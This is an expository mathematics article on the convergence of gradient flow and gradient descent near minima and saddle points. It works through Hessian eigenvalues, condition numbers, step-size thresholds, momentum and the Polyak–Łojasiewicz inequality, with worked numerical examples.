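# Linear convergence of gradient flow near a minimum, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

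## Gradient flow, the Hessian and what linear convergence means

Mathematical optimisation is the search for a point where a function takes its smallest value. In neural network training, the function f is the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training data, and the variable x is the list of the network's parameters, of which a large model has billions. Nobody can solve for the best x directly, so training starts from some point and moves downhill. How quickly it approaches a minimum depends largely on the shape of f near its minima.

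The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f at x. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a short step the opposite way:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_k)

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. Farina (2025), in *Gradient descent and descent lemmas*, motivates the rule by replacing f near x_k with its tangent plane. That plane falls fastest in the direction −∇f(x_k), and a safe η depends on how far from x_k the plane remains a good approximation to f.

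### The flow and its energy identity

Gradient flow is the same motion with the steps smoothed out. The point x(t) now moves continuously, and its velocity at each moment is the negative gradient at the place it has reached:

dx/dt = −∇f(x(t))

Gradient descent approximates the flow in short time steps of length η. The velocity hardly changes over such a short interval, so x(t + η) ≈ x(t) + η·dx/dt = x(t) − η∇f(x(t)), which is one gradient descent step. This is Euler's method for approximating a differential equation, and *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) presents gradient descent as the Euler discretisation of the flow. Taking k steps corresponds roughly to running the flow until t = kη, so a thousand steps of size 0.01 correspond to t = 10. Each step introduces an error proportional to η², and reaching a fixed time t takes t/η steps, so the total error at that time is proportional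 to η. For large η, gradient descent can behave completely differently from the flow.

Continuous time makes the proofs shorter, mainly because of one identity. Differentiate the loss along the trajectory with the chain rule and substitute the equation of the flow:

df/dt = ⟨∇f(x), dx/dt⟩ = ⟨∇f(x), −∇f(x)⟩ = −‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the ordinary dot product. By this energy identity, the loss never rises along the flow and falls at a rate equal to the squared norm of the gradient. The derivation assumes only that f has a gradient.

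Let f* be the infimum of f, the greatest number that f never goes below, whether or not f attains it. Integrating the identity from 0 to t shows that the integral of ‖∇f‖² equals f(x(0)) − f(x(t)), which is at most f(x(0)) − f*. The average of ‖∇f‖² over that time is therefore at most (f(x(0)) − f*)/t, so at some moment before t the slope ‖∇f‖ is no larger than √((f(x(0)) − f*)/t). Chewi proves this for any f that is twice continuously differentiable and has a minimum.

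The bound does not show that the loss is small, because the slope can be small where the loss is large. Farina's example is the function ε·log(1 + eˣ), whose slope never exceeds ε. With ε = 0.001, the loss at x = 10,000 is about 10 above its infimum of zero, although the slope is only about 0.001. A convergence rate for the loss needs a further assumption that relates the size of the gradient to f(x) − f*. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) with μ positive, is such an assumption.

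### Critical points and curvature

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. The flow stands still there, whether the point is a minimum, a maximum or neither. Telling these apart takes second derivatives. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second partial derivative of f with respect to x_i and x_j. At a critical point x*, a small displacement v changes the loss by

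f(x* + v) − f(x*) = ½ vᵀ∇²f(x*)v + terms much smaller than ‖v‖²

An eigenvalue of a matrix H is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v, the eigenvector, satisfies Hv = λv. When the second derivatives of the loss f are continuous, its Hessian is symmetric. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d real eigenvalues (counting repeats) with mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are curvatures, so moving a small distance s from a minimum along the eigenvector for λ changes f by about ½λs². The smallest and largest eigenvalues are written λ_min and λ_max.

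Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove the two standard tests from this expansion. At a local minimum, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least zero, since a negative one would give a direction of descent. A critical point where every eigenvalue is positive is a strict local minimum, meaning the function is lower there than at any other nearby point, and is called a nondegenerate minimum. If the Hessian has eigenvalues of both signs, the critical point is a saddle point, as at the origin for x² − y², where the surface curves up along one axis and down along the other.

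The tests are inconclusive when the second derivative is zero. The function x⁴ has a strict minimum at the origin, but its second derivative there is 12·0² = 0, so the minimum is degenerate. The function x³ also has zero first and second derivatives at the origin, but it has no minimum.

Convergence theorems usually add assumptions that hold over a whole region. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. Farina notes that for twice differentiable functions this means every Hessian eigenvalue lies between −L and L. "Smooth" has a different meaning in the rest of mathematics, where a smooth function has derivatives of every order. The function x⁴ is smooth in that sense but is not L-smooth on the whole line for any L, because its second derivative 12x² grows without limit. On the interval from −1 to 1 it is L-smooth with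 L = 12.

L-smoothness bounds the curvature from above but allows it to be negative, which convexity rules out. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. For twice differentiable f, this means that no Hessian eigenvalue is negative at any point. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. A twice differentiable f is μ-strongly convex, with μ > 0, if every Hessian eigenvalue is at least μ at every point. Such a function has exactly one minimiser. The function x⁴ is convex but not strongly convex.

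When f is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, the condition number κ = L/μ is the ratio of the largest curvature allowed to the smallest. At a nondegenerate minimum, the corresponding ratio is λ_max/λ_min, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the smallest. The level sets of f are spheres when κ = 1 and can be long and narrow when κ is large.

### Why "linear" means exponential

Numerical analysts classify algorithms by how the error at one step compares with the error at the step before. Convergence is linear if there is a constant C < 1 such that

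‖x_{k+1} − x*‖ ≤ C‖x_k − x*‖

for every k. After k steps the error is at most Cᵏ times its starting value, which is exponential decay, and many authors do call it exponential convergence. The word "linear" refers to digits. As Bandeira and colleagues explain, the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of steps. With C = 0.1 each step adds one decimal digit, and with C = 0.9 a digit takes about 22 steps. Newton's method, which uses the Hessian as well as the gradient, often converges quadratically instead, roughly doubling the number of correct digits each time, at a much higher cost per step.

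In continuous time, linear convergence means that the error is at most a constant times e^(−ct) for some c > 0. Sampling the flow at intervals of η gives the discrete version with C = e^(−cη). Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes a fixed time of about 2.3/c. Sublinear convergence is slower than every such exponential. The usual example is 1/t, where each further digit multiplies the total time by ten.

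| Error to reach | e^(−t) | e^(−t/1000) | 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | t ≈ 4.6 | t ≈ 4,605 | t = 100 |
| 10^-4 | t ≈ 9.2 | t ≈ 9,210 | t = 10,000 |
| 10^-8 | t ≈ 18.4 | t ≈ 18,421 | t = 100,000,000 |

The middle column shows that linear convergence can be slow. An exponential with a tiny rate constant is larger than 1/t at first, matches it at an error of about 10^-4, and is far smaller afterwards. For someone who needs only two digits of accuracy, the constant may matter much more than the kind of convergence a theorem guarantees.

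Both kinds come out of a single formula for convex functions. If f is μ-strongly convex with minimiser x*, gradient flow satisfies a bound that Chewi sets as an exercise:

f(x(t)) − f* ≤ μ‖x(0) − x*‖² / (2(e^(2μt) − 1))

For large t the right-hand side decays like e^(−2μt). The distance ‖x(t) − x*‖ decays like e^(−μt), with half the exponent, because near a minimum the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the distance. As μ shrinks to zero, so that f is only convex, e^(2μt) − 1 approaches 2μt, the factors of μ cancel, and the right-hand side becomes ‖x(0) − x*‖²/(4t), which decays like 1/t instead of exponentially.

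That slowdown is real. For any time T, an example is the function equal to (R/2T)·x for positive x and zero elsewhere, with the flow starting at x = R. The slope is constant, so the point moves left at speed R/2T and has covered half the distance to the minimum by time T. The loss is then R²/(4T), which equals the bound. The function is convex but has no curvature where x is positive, so its slope can be gentle enough to make the descent as slow as the bound allows.

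### One valley, two speeds

A quadratic with two unequal curvatures shows where the constant in the exponent comes from. Take

f(x, y) = ½(x² + 100y²)

and start at (1, 1). (In this example x and y are single coordinates.) The gradient is (x, 100y), and the Hessian is the same everywhere, with eigenvalue 1 along the x-axis and eigenvalue 100 along the y-axis, so κ = 100. The flow splits into two separate equations, dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −100y, with solutions

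x(t) = e^(−t),  y(t) = e^(−100t)

Each coordinate decays exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. At t = 0.05, y has dropped to 0.007 while x is 0.95. At t = 1, x is 0.37 and y is about 4 × 10^-44. Eliminating t gives the path y = x¹⁰⁰, so the point drops almost straight down to the valley floor and then moves along it to the origin.

The loss has the same two phases. It falls from 50.5 to 0.45 by t = 0.05, a drop of more than 99 per cent. The remainder comes almost entirely from x and decays like ½e^(−2t). The asymptotic rate describes this slower second phase. The energy identity holds here because the squared gradient norm, e^(−2t) + 10,000e^(−200t), is minus the time derivative of the loss.

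The same analysis applies to any quadratic f* + ½(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*), even if its axes do not line up with the coordinate axes. The component of the displacement from x* along each eigenvector of H is e^(−λt) times its starting value, where λ is the eigenvalue for that direction. When all the eigenvalues are positive, the component along the smallest one decays most slowly. Almost every start has some component in this slow direction, but the start (0, 1) in the example has none, so its whole error decays like e^(−100t). Gradient descent is also slowed by the steep direction, which limits the step size (here to less than 0.02) even after the error in that direction has become negligible.

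### Minima that are not isolated

Replacing the coefficient 100 with zero gives the quadratic f(x, y) = ½x². Every point of the line x = 0 is then a minimiser, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0. The flow from (1, 1) moves straight to (0, 1), and its distance from that point is e^(−t), even though a rate equal to the smallest eigenvalue would mean no convergence. The zero eigenvalue does not slow the flow because it can reach a minimiser without moving in the flat direction.

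The function ½x² + y⁴ has the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 1 and 0, but here the flow must also move along y, where the curvature shrinks to zero as the flow approaches the minimum. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, cite x⁴ as the standard case in which gradient descent converges only sublinearly. So when the Hessian at a minimum has a zero eigenvalue, it does not determine even whether convergence is linear or sublinear.

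This case is typical for neural networks. Suppose a model with m parameters must match n numbers exactly, one per output for each training example. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, point out that when m > n, the exact solutions typically form a continuous surface of dimension m − n, so none of them is isolated. They also show that for squared-error loss, the Hessian at an exact solution is JᵀJ, where J is the n × m matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. JᵀJ has rank at most n, so at least m − n of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero.

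In a small example, a model outputs the product of its two parameters, a and b, and is fitted to one data point with target 1, so the loss is f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)². The minimisers are the points of the hyperbola ab = 1. At (1, 1) the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is tangent to the hyperbola.

Convexity also fails, however small the neighbourhood. Where f is convex, the midpoint of two minimisers must also be a minimiser, but the midpoint of two points on one branch of a hyperbola lies off the curve. Liu and colleagues make this argument for over-parameterised models in general, whose solution surfaces are usually curved, and conclude that convexity is the wrong tool for them even locally. They caution that the largest networks train on so much data that an exact fit may not exist. Such models may look over-parameterised for most of training, but not once the loss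 is small.

Besides too many parameters, Rebjock and Boumal list symmetries and redundant parameterisations as sources of the problem. The hyperbola has both, since multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. They also observe that algorithms often still converge quickly near such minima, as the flow on ½x² does.

Two questions remain. What sets the convergence rate near a minimum where all the curvatures are positive but the function is not exactly quadratic? And when the minimisers form a curve or a surface, so that some curvatures must be zero, what condition can replace positive curvature and still guarantee exponential convergence?

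## Near a nondegenerate minimum the smallest Hessian eigenvalue sets the speed

On a quadratic function, the error of gradient flow along each eigenvector of the Hessian decays exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. Other functions are approximately quadratic near a nondegenerate minimum, and the approximation improves as the flow approaches the minimum, so the same rates hold there up to an arbitrarily small correction.

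### The local theorem and its proof

Let f be twice continuously differentiable near a nondegenerate minimum x*, and let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian at x*. Assume f(x*) = f* (if the minimum is only local, read f(x*) for f* throughout). For every ε between 0 and λ_min there is a radius r > 0 such that every gradient flow starting within r of x* satisfies, for all t ≥ 0,

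e^(−(λ_max+ε)t)‖x(0) − x*‖ ≤ ‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ e^(−(λ_min−ε)t)‖x(0) − x*‖

To prove this, note first that the eigenvalues of the Hessian vary continuously with x. Some ball around x* is therefore small enough that every eigenvalue of ∇²f(x) in it lies between λ_min − ε and λ_max + ε. Let r be its radius, and write u = x − x*. The gradient is zero at x*, so its value at x is the change it accumulates along the straight segment from x* to x:

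∇f(x) = A(x)u, where A(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇²f(x* + su) ds

The matrix A(x) is an average of Hessians inside the ball, so its eigenvalues lie in the same interval. Hence

(λ_min − ε)‖u‖² ≤ ⟨∇f(x), u⟩ ≤ (λ_max + ε)‖u‖²

Chewi proves that bounds of this kind are equivalent to bounds on the Hessian for functions on the whole space, by the same integration along a segment. Now follow half the squared distance, V = ½‖x(t) − x*‖². Its derivative along the flow is

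dV/dt = ⟨dx/dt, u⟩ = −⟨∇f(x), u⟩

Since ‖u‖² = 2V, the two bounds become

−2(λ_max + ε)V ≤ dV/dt ≤ −2(λ_min − ε)V

The right-hand inequality implies that the product V·e^(2(λ_min−ε)t) never increases, so V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−2(λ_min−ε)t). The left-hand inequality gives the lower bound on V in the same way, and taking square roots gives the theorem. The flow stays in the ball because V decreases while the flow is inside it.

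The loss follows from the distance. Integrating the Hessian twice along the segment shows that f(x) − f* lies between ½(λ_min − ε)‖u‖² and ½(λ_max + ε)‖u‖², so

f(x(t)) − f* ≤ ½(λ_max + ε)‖x(0) − x*‖² e^(−2(λ_min−ε)t)

The matching lower bound swaps λ_min − ε and λ_max + ε. The exponents are twice those for the distance.

A quantity such as V, which decreases along every trajectory near an equilibrium, is called a Lyapunov function. In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov proved more generally that an equilibrium of a differential equation attracts every nearby trajectory if all the eigenvalues of the equation's linear approximation there have negative real part. For gradient flow that approximation is du/dt = −Hu, where H is the Hessian at x*, and its eigenvalues are −λ_min, …, −λ_max. The theorem above applies Lyapunov's result to gradient flow and adds the convergence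 rates.

### How close the flow has to start

The proof leaves the radius r unspecified. To estimate it, suppose the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant M, meaning ‖∇²f(x) − ∇²f(y)‖ ≤ M‖x − y‖, where the norm of a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Then the eigenvalues at distance r from x* differ from those at x* by at most Mr. Setting ε = λ_min/2 guarantees half the ideal rate and gives r = λ_min/(2M).

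This estimate is conservative by a factor of two. At a point a fraction s of the way from x* to x, the Hessian differs from its value at x* by at most sM‖u‖. The mean of s over the segment is ½, so the average A(x) differs from the Hessian at x* by at most ½M‖u‖. The rate at distance ρ is therefore at least λ_min − ½Mρ, which is at least λ_min/2 for ρ ≤ λ_min/M.

A cubic example shows that no argument from λ_min and M alone could do better. Take

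f(x) = ½λx² − (M/6)x³

so that f'(x) = λx − ½Mx². At x = λ/M the slope is exactly half of λx. At x = 2λ/M the slope vanishes, because the function has a local maximum there, and a flow that starts beyond it runs off to infinity.

A small λ_min therefore both slows convergence and shrinks the region in which the theorem applies. With M = 1 and λ_min = 0.001, the cautious radius is 0.0005.

### When the ε is unnecessary

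The ε looks harmless, but a bound with exponent λ_min − ε exceeds one with exponent λ_min by the factor e^(εt), which grows without limit. If the Hessian is Lipschitz, a constant factor is enough instead. Writing ρ for ‖x(t) − x*‖, the estimate of the last few paragraphs reads

dρ/dt ≤ −λ_min ρ + ½Mρ²

Solving this with an equals sign gives, for every start with ρ(0) < 2λ_min/M,

‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ e^(−λ_min t)‖x(0) − x*‖ / (1 − M‖x(0) − x*‖/(2λ_min))

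From a start at distance λ_min/M, the denominator is ½, so the nonlinearity at most doubles the error that the quadratic would have.

Much weaker smoothness also suffices. The Hessian is Hölder continuous at x* with exponent α, where 0 < α ≤ 1, if it differs from H by at most M‖x − x*‖^α. More generally, let ω(ρ) be an increasing function that bounds the difference at distance ρ. Then log ρ changes at a rate of at most −λ_min + ω(ρ), and the total excess over the ideal exponent is the integral of ω(ρ(t)) over all time. By the theorem with ε = λ_min/2, the distance ρ(t) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ_min t/2). Substituting s for that decaying distance shows that the excess is finite whenever

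∫₀ ω(s)/s ds < ∞

where the integral runs from 0 to some small positive number. This is the Dini condition. Every Hölder function satisfies it, because s^α/s has a finite integral near zero for any α > 0.

Continuity alone does not imply the Dini condition, and without it the ε can be indispensable. Consider a function of one variable whose derivative for small positive x is

f'(x) = x(1 − 1/log(1/x))

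with f'(−x) = −f'(x). Write ℓ = log(1/x). The second derivative is 1 − 1/ℓ − 1/ℓ², which tends to 1 as x → 0, so f is twice continuously differentiable and has a nondegenerate minimum at zero with λ_min = 1. But the approach to 1 is extremely slow. At x = 10^-10 the curvature is still only about 0.955.

To solve the flow, track ℓ instead of x. Since dℓ/dt = −(1/x)·dx/dt = 1 − 1/ℓ, separating variables gives ℓ + log(ℓ − 1) = t + c for a constant c. Taking exponentials,

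x(t) = (ℓ(t) − 1)·e^(−c)·e^(−t)

and ℓ(t) grows like t. So x(t) is of order t·e^(−t), and no constant C makes x(t) ≤ Ce^(−t) for all time. From x(0) = e^(−2), the distance is 8.8 times larger than e^(−t)x(0) at t = 10 and about 96 times larger at t = 100. The theorem still holds, since t·e^(−t) is eventually smaller than e^(−(1−ε)t) for every positive ε.

Eynard-Bontemps and Navas (2022), in *On the failure of linearization for germs of C¹ hyperbolic vector fields*, study a family of such equations with the same linear part, dx/dt = −x/(1 + α/log x), whose solutions satisfy x|log x|^α = Ce^(−t). For large t the distance is then of order t^(−α)e^(−t), so the extra factor can be any power of t and can speed up or slow down the flow.

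Their question is part of a larger search for coordinates in which a nonlinear flow becomes exactly linear. Teschl's *Ordinary Differential Equations and Dynamical Systems* covers the basic result, the Hartman–Grobman theorem. Near any critical point whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, some continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse turns gradient flow into its linear approximation. This is too weak to determine convergence rates, because a continuous change of coordinates can change an exponent. For example, on the positive half-line, the substitution y = x² turns dx/dt = −x into dy/dt = −2y. Coordinates that are continuously differentiable in both directions preserve exponents, because near x* they stretch or shrink distances by at most a bounded factor.

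Philip Hartman proved in 1960 that a Lipschitz derivative is enough for such coordinates to exist near an attracting fixed point, which for gradient flow means a Lipschitz Hessian. Tong and Li (2026), in *Complete characterization of planar C¹ linearizability and optimal conjugacy regularity*, found the exact smoothness threshold for maps of the plane. For gradient flow in the plane, the map that takes each point to its position one unit of time later has eigenvalues e^(−λ_min) and e^(−λ_max) at x*, so a Hessian with Hölder exponent above 1 − 1/κ suffices, where κ is the condition number there.

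For κ = 100 that means an exponent above 0.99, so the Hessian is nearly Lipschitz. The upper bound on the distance needs only the Dini condition, for any κ. Below the threshold, some maps with the same eigenvalues admit no such coordinates, but these are general maps of the plane and may not come from a gradient flow.

### The direction in which trajectories arrive

The theorem allows any rate between λ_min and λ_max, but almost every trajectory converges at the slowest rate, λ_min. Bégout, Bolte and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Gradient extremals, talwegs, valleys, and directional alignment for generic gradient descent* for functions with three continuous derivatives whose Hessian at x* has distinct positive eigenvalues λ_min = λ_1 < λ_2 < … < λ_d = λ_max, with eigenvectors v_1, …, v_d. They use Hartman's coordinates, which agree with the original ones to first order at x*. In these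 coordinates the error component along each v_i decays exactly like e^(−λ_i t), so the slowest nonzero component eventually dominates.

For almost every starting point near x*, the component along v_1 is nonzero, so the distance to x* decays like e^(−λ_1 t) and the direction from x* to x(t) tends to v_1 or −v_1. The remaining starting points form a curved surface of dimension d − 1, which has zero volume, and almost all of their trajectories converge along v_2 at rate λ_2. Within that surface, the starting points that converge at rate λ_3 or faster form a surface of dimension d − 2, and so on down to a single curve through x* on which the flow converges at the fastest rate, λ_d. For the quadratic ½(x² + 100y²), that curve is the y-axis.

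A flow that starts very close to the exceptional set initially converges about as fast as one that starts in it. On the same quadratic, let the flow begin at (10^-10, 1). The y-coordinate dominates until t ≈ 0.23, when the distance to the minimum is about 10^-10, and then the rate drops from 100 to 1. A run from this start that stops at six digits of accuracy would never reach the asymptotic rate.

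Bégout and colleagues also extend this result from a neighbourhood to the whole space. If f tends to infinity in every direction and its Hessian has distinct, nonzero eigenvalues at each critical point, then from almost every starting point the flow converges to a local minimum and aligns with the eigenvector of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue there.

The speed of this alignment is less predictable than the speed of convergence. On a quadratic, the angle between x(t) − x* and v_1 shrinks like e^(−(λ_2−λ_1)t), because the second-slowest component decays that much faster than the slowest. For smooth functions whose eigenvalues satisfy an additional condition, Bégout and colleagues prove that the angle is at most of order

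e^(−(λ_2−λ_1)t) + e^(−λ_1 t)

Their example shows where the second term comes from. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ½λ_1x₁² + ½λ_2x₂² + a·x₁²x₂

with a ≠ 0 and λ_2 > 2λ_1. The second coordinate obeys dx₂/dt = −λ_2x₂ − a·x₁². Once x₁ behaves like Ce^(−λ_1 t), the last term keeps pushing x₂ away from zero, and x₂ settles to −aC²e^(−2λ_1 t)/(λ_2 − 2λ_1) instead of decaying like e^(−λ_2 t). In effect the valley floor is a parabola, and the flow runs along it towards the minimum. The angle with the x₁-axis is the ratio of the two coordinates, which is of order e^(−λ_1 t). For λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 100, a quadratic would align like e^(−99t), whereas this function aligns like e^(−t).

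The additional condition excludes resonances, in which one eigenvalue equals a sum of two or more eigenvalues, repetitions allowed. If λ_2 = 2λ_1 in the example, the term driving x₂ decays at the same rate as x₂ would on its own, and x₂ is of order t·e^(−2λ_1 t). The factor t appears even though f is a polynomial, so it does not come from a lack of smoothness. It affects only the angle, since x₁ still decays like e^(−λ_1 t).

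Alignment holds for regions of starting points as well as for single trajectories. Bégout and colleagues define the valley of width w around x* as the set of points where ∇f is an eigenvector of the Hessian for its smallest eigenvalue, up to a relative error of at most w. If the flow carries along any set of starting points near x* with positive volume, the fraction of the moving set's volume that lies in the valley tends to 1, however small w is, which they compare with the way rivers form.

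### Saddle points: the way in and the way out

The same linear approximation describes the flow near a saddle point whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue. The flow decays along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and grows along those with negative eigenvalues. On ½(x² − y²), the solutions are x(t) = x(0)e^(−t) and y(t) = y(0)e^t, so the flow converges to the saddle only from points on the x-axis.

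For a general f, the x-axis becomes a curved surface called the stable manifold. It consists of the nearby points whose flow stays close to the saddle and converges to it. Its dimension is the number of positive eigenvalues, and at the saddle it is tangent to their eigenvectors. In *Notes on the stable manifold theorem*, Climenhaga (2012) uses a method due to Oskar Perron to prove that this manifold exists.

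Place the saddle at the origin and write the flow as dx/dt = −Hx + F(x), where F(x) is much smaller than ‖x‖ near the origin. Split x into its part x_s along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and its part x_u along those with negative eigenvalues, and split F likewise. Fix a small starting value a for x_s. A trajectory that converges to the saddle must satisfy both

x_s(t) = e^(−Ht)a + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−H(t−s))F_s(x(s)) ds

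x_u(t) = −∫ₜ^∞ e^(−H(t−s))F_u(x(s)) ds

The first equation is the usual solution formula for a linear equation with a forcing term. The second integrates over future times, because any other value of x_u(t) would add a part that grows exponentially, and the trajectory would escape.

The right-hand sides map any decaying curve to another decaying curve. Near the origin, F is so small that this map brings any two such curves closer together by a fixed factor, so repeating it leads to the only curve that it leaves unchanged. That curve is a trajectory of the flow, and its value of x_u at time zero is the height of the stable manifold above a. Climenhaga carries this out among curves that decay at least like e^(−ξt), where ξ can be any number below the smallest positive eigenvalue, so the proof also gives the convergence rate. On the stable manifold, the smallest positive eigenvalue sets this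 rate, as λ_min does at a minimum.

The argument works whenever there is a gap between two groups of eigenvalues and ξ lies in the gap; the second group need not be negative. It then gives a strong stable manifold, made up of the trajectories that converge fastest. At a minimum, this recovers the exceptional sets of the previous subsection for functions that are only twice continuously differentiable.

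The function ½x² − ½y² + x²y has a saddle at the origin with a curved stable manifold. Its gradient flow is dx/dt = −x − 2xy, dy/dt = y − x². Substituting y = cx² into these equations and keeping the x² terms gives −2c = c − 1, so c = 1/3 and the stable manifold is approximately the parabola y = x²/3 near the origin. The point (0.3, 0) on the x-axis is therefore about 0.03 below the manifold, and the flow from there eventually moves away from the saddle.

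The time it takes to leave depends on the distance δ from the stable manifold. If the Hessian's negative eigenvalue is λ, the component in that direction grows like δe^(|λ|t) and reaches size 1 after a time of

log(1/δ)/|λ|

When there are several negative eigenvalues, the most negative one usually determines the escape time. The estimate holds as long as the quadratic approximation does, so in practice the 1 in log(1/δ) stands for the distance at which that approximation breaks down. The escape time grows only logarithmically as the start gets closer to the manifold. With |λ| = 1, a start at δ = 10^-6 leaves after about 13.8 units of time, and a start a thousand times closer takes only 6.9 units longer.

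The eigenvalue matters much more. With |λ| = 0.01, the flow needs about 1,382 units of time from δ = 10^-6 and stays within 0.1 of the manifold for the first 1,151. Over that period, motion in the escaping direction lowers the loss by only 0.00005, so the loss curve looks flat even though the flow is speeding up exponentially.

The stable manifold of a saddle has fewer dimensions than the space, so it has zero volume, but it is never empty if the saddle has no zero eigenvalues. When some eigenvalues are zero, it is less obvious that any trajectory converges to the saddle. In *Gradient flows and the Łojasiewicz inequality, with an application to higher-order criticality*, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2024) prove that if f is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series, every saddle has a gradient flow line converging to it. They also show that having infinitely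 many derivatives is not enough, using the counterexample sin(6π/x)·e^(−1/x²), which extends smoothly to x = 0. That point is neither a minimum nor a maximum, and there are other critical points arbitrarily close to it on both sides, which block every trajectory from reaching it.

### Gradient descent and the threshold 2/λ_max

Gradient descent obeys a similar local theorem with one new restriction. Since ∇f(x_k) = A(x_k)(x_k − x*), with the same averaged Hessian as before, one step gives

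x_{k+1} − x* = (I − ηA(x_k))(x_k − x*)

where I is the identity matrix. Near x*, the matrix A(x_k) is close to H, so a step multiplies the error along the eigenvector for λ_i by about 1 − ηλ_i. The distance to x* then shrinks at each step by a factor of at most

max |1 − ηλ_i|

up to an ε as before, with the maximum over all the eigenvalues. It always occurs at λ_min or λ_max. For small η the factor is 1 − ηλ_min, and k steps multiply the error by (1 − ηλ_min)^k ≈ e^(−λ_min ηk), in agreement with the flow at time t = ηk.

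The factor is below 1 exactly when η < 2/λ_max. Above that threshold, a step overshoots the minimum in the steepest direction and lands farther away on the other side. The minimum then repels gradient descent from almost every nearby start, although it attracts every nearby gradient flow. With λ_max = 100 and η = 0.021, a step multiplies the error in that direction by −1.1, so the error alternates in sign and grows tenfold about every 24 steps. This linear analysis does not describe what happens once the error is large, which matters for the step sizes people use in training.

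Increasing η speeds up the slow direction until the steep direction becomes the bottleneck. The two are equal when 1 − ηλ_min = ηλ_max − 1, that is, at η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max), and the factor is then

(κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

*Polyak's heavy ball method achieves accelerated local rate of convergence* (Kassing and Weissmann, 2024) cites this as the best local rate of gradient descent with a constant step. For λ_min = 1 and λ_max = 100, the rate is 99/101 ≈ 0.980, so reducing the distance by a factor of a million takes about 690 steps. The table shows how the number of steps depends on η.

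| Step size η | Factor along the flattest direction | Factor along the steepest direction | Steps to shrink the distance a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0 | about 1,375 |
| 0.019 | 0.981 | −0.9 | about 720 |
| 0.0198 | 0.980 | −0.980 | about 690 |
| 0.0199 | 0.980 | −0.99 | about 1,375 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | −1 | never |
| 0.021 | 0.979 | −1.1 | the distance grows |

The optimal step is only one per cent below the threshold, so increasing it by little more than one per cent makes the method fail, while halving it roughly doubles the number of steps. The figure of 690 also follows almost directly from the flow. With λ_min = 1, the flow needs a time of log(10^6) ≈ 13.8 to shrink the distance a millionfold. A stable step covers at most 0.02 units of time, so the method needs about 13.8/0.02 = 690 steps. In general, the number of steps is about κ/2 times the logarithm of the factor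 by which the distance shrinks, so it grows in proportion to the condition number κ.

Gradient descent converges fastest at the step size η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max), which is also where the iterates stop aligning with the flattest eigenvector. Bégout and colleagues show that below this value, almost all iterates approach x* along that eigenvector, as the flow does. Above it, the steepest component shrinks most slowly, and the iterates jump from one side of the minimum to the other along the steepest eigenvector. At exactly this value, both components shrink equally fast, and on a quadratic the direction of the error alternates forever between two fixed directions.

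Momentum weakens the dependence on κ. The heavy ball method, which the Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak introduced in 1964, adds to each gradient step a multiple of the previous displacement:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_k) + β(x_k − x_{k−1})

With the best η and β, the heavy ball method's local factor is (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), as Kassing and Weissmann recount. For κ = 100 this is 9/11 ≈ 0.82, which reduces the 690 steps to about 69. The improvement is only local, because with these parameters the method never converges from some distant starting points on some strongly convex functions.

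## The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and the rate it gives

The proofs near a nondegenerate minimum track the distance from x(t) to one known point x*, and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at x* sets the rate. When the minimisers form a curve or a surface, neither step works, because nobody knows beforehand which minimiser the flow will reach and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality avoids both problems by involving only the loss and its gradient. A function f satisfies it with constant μ > 0 if

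½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*)

for every x in the space (global PL) or for every x in a stated region (local PL). Some authors drop the ½, which doubles the constant.

The parabola ½μx² satisfies the inequality with equality, so PL requires f to be at least as steep as this parabola at the same height above the infimum. At a critical point x the gradient is zero, so the inequality gives f(x) = f*. Under global PL, every critical point is therefore a global minimiser, which rules out saddle points and local minima that are not global. If f is also L-smooth, then ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2L(f − f*). Combined with PL, this gives μ ≤ L, so the condition number κ = L/μ is at least 1.

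The convergence rate takes one line. By the energy identity, the gap f(x(t)) − f* changes at the rate −‖∇f‖², which PL bounds above by −2μ(f − f*). The product of the gap and e^(2μt) therefore never increases, and

f(x(t)) − f* ≤ e^(−2μt)(f(x(0)) − f*)

The argument needs no convexity, no second derivatives and no unique minimiser.

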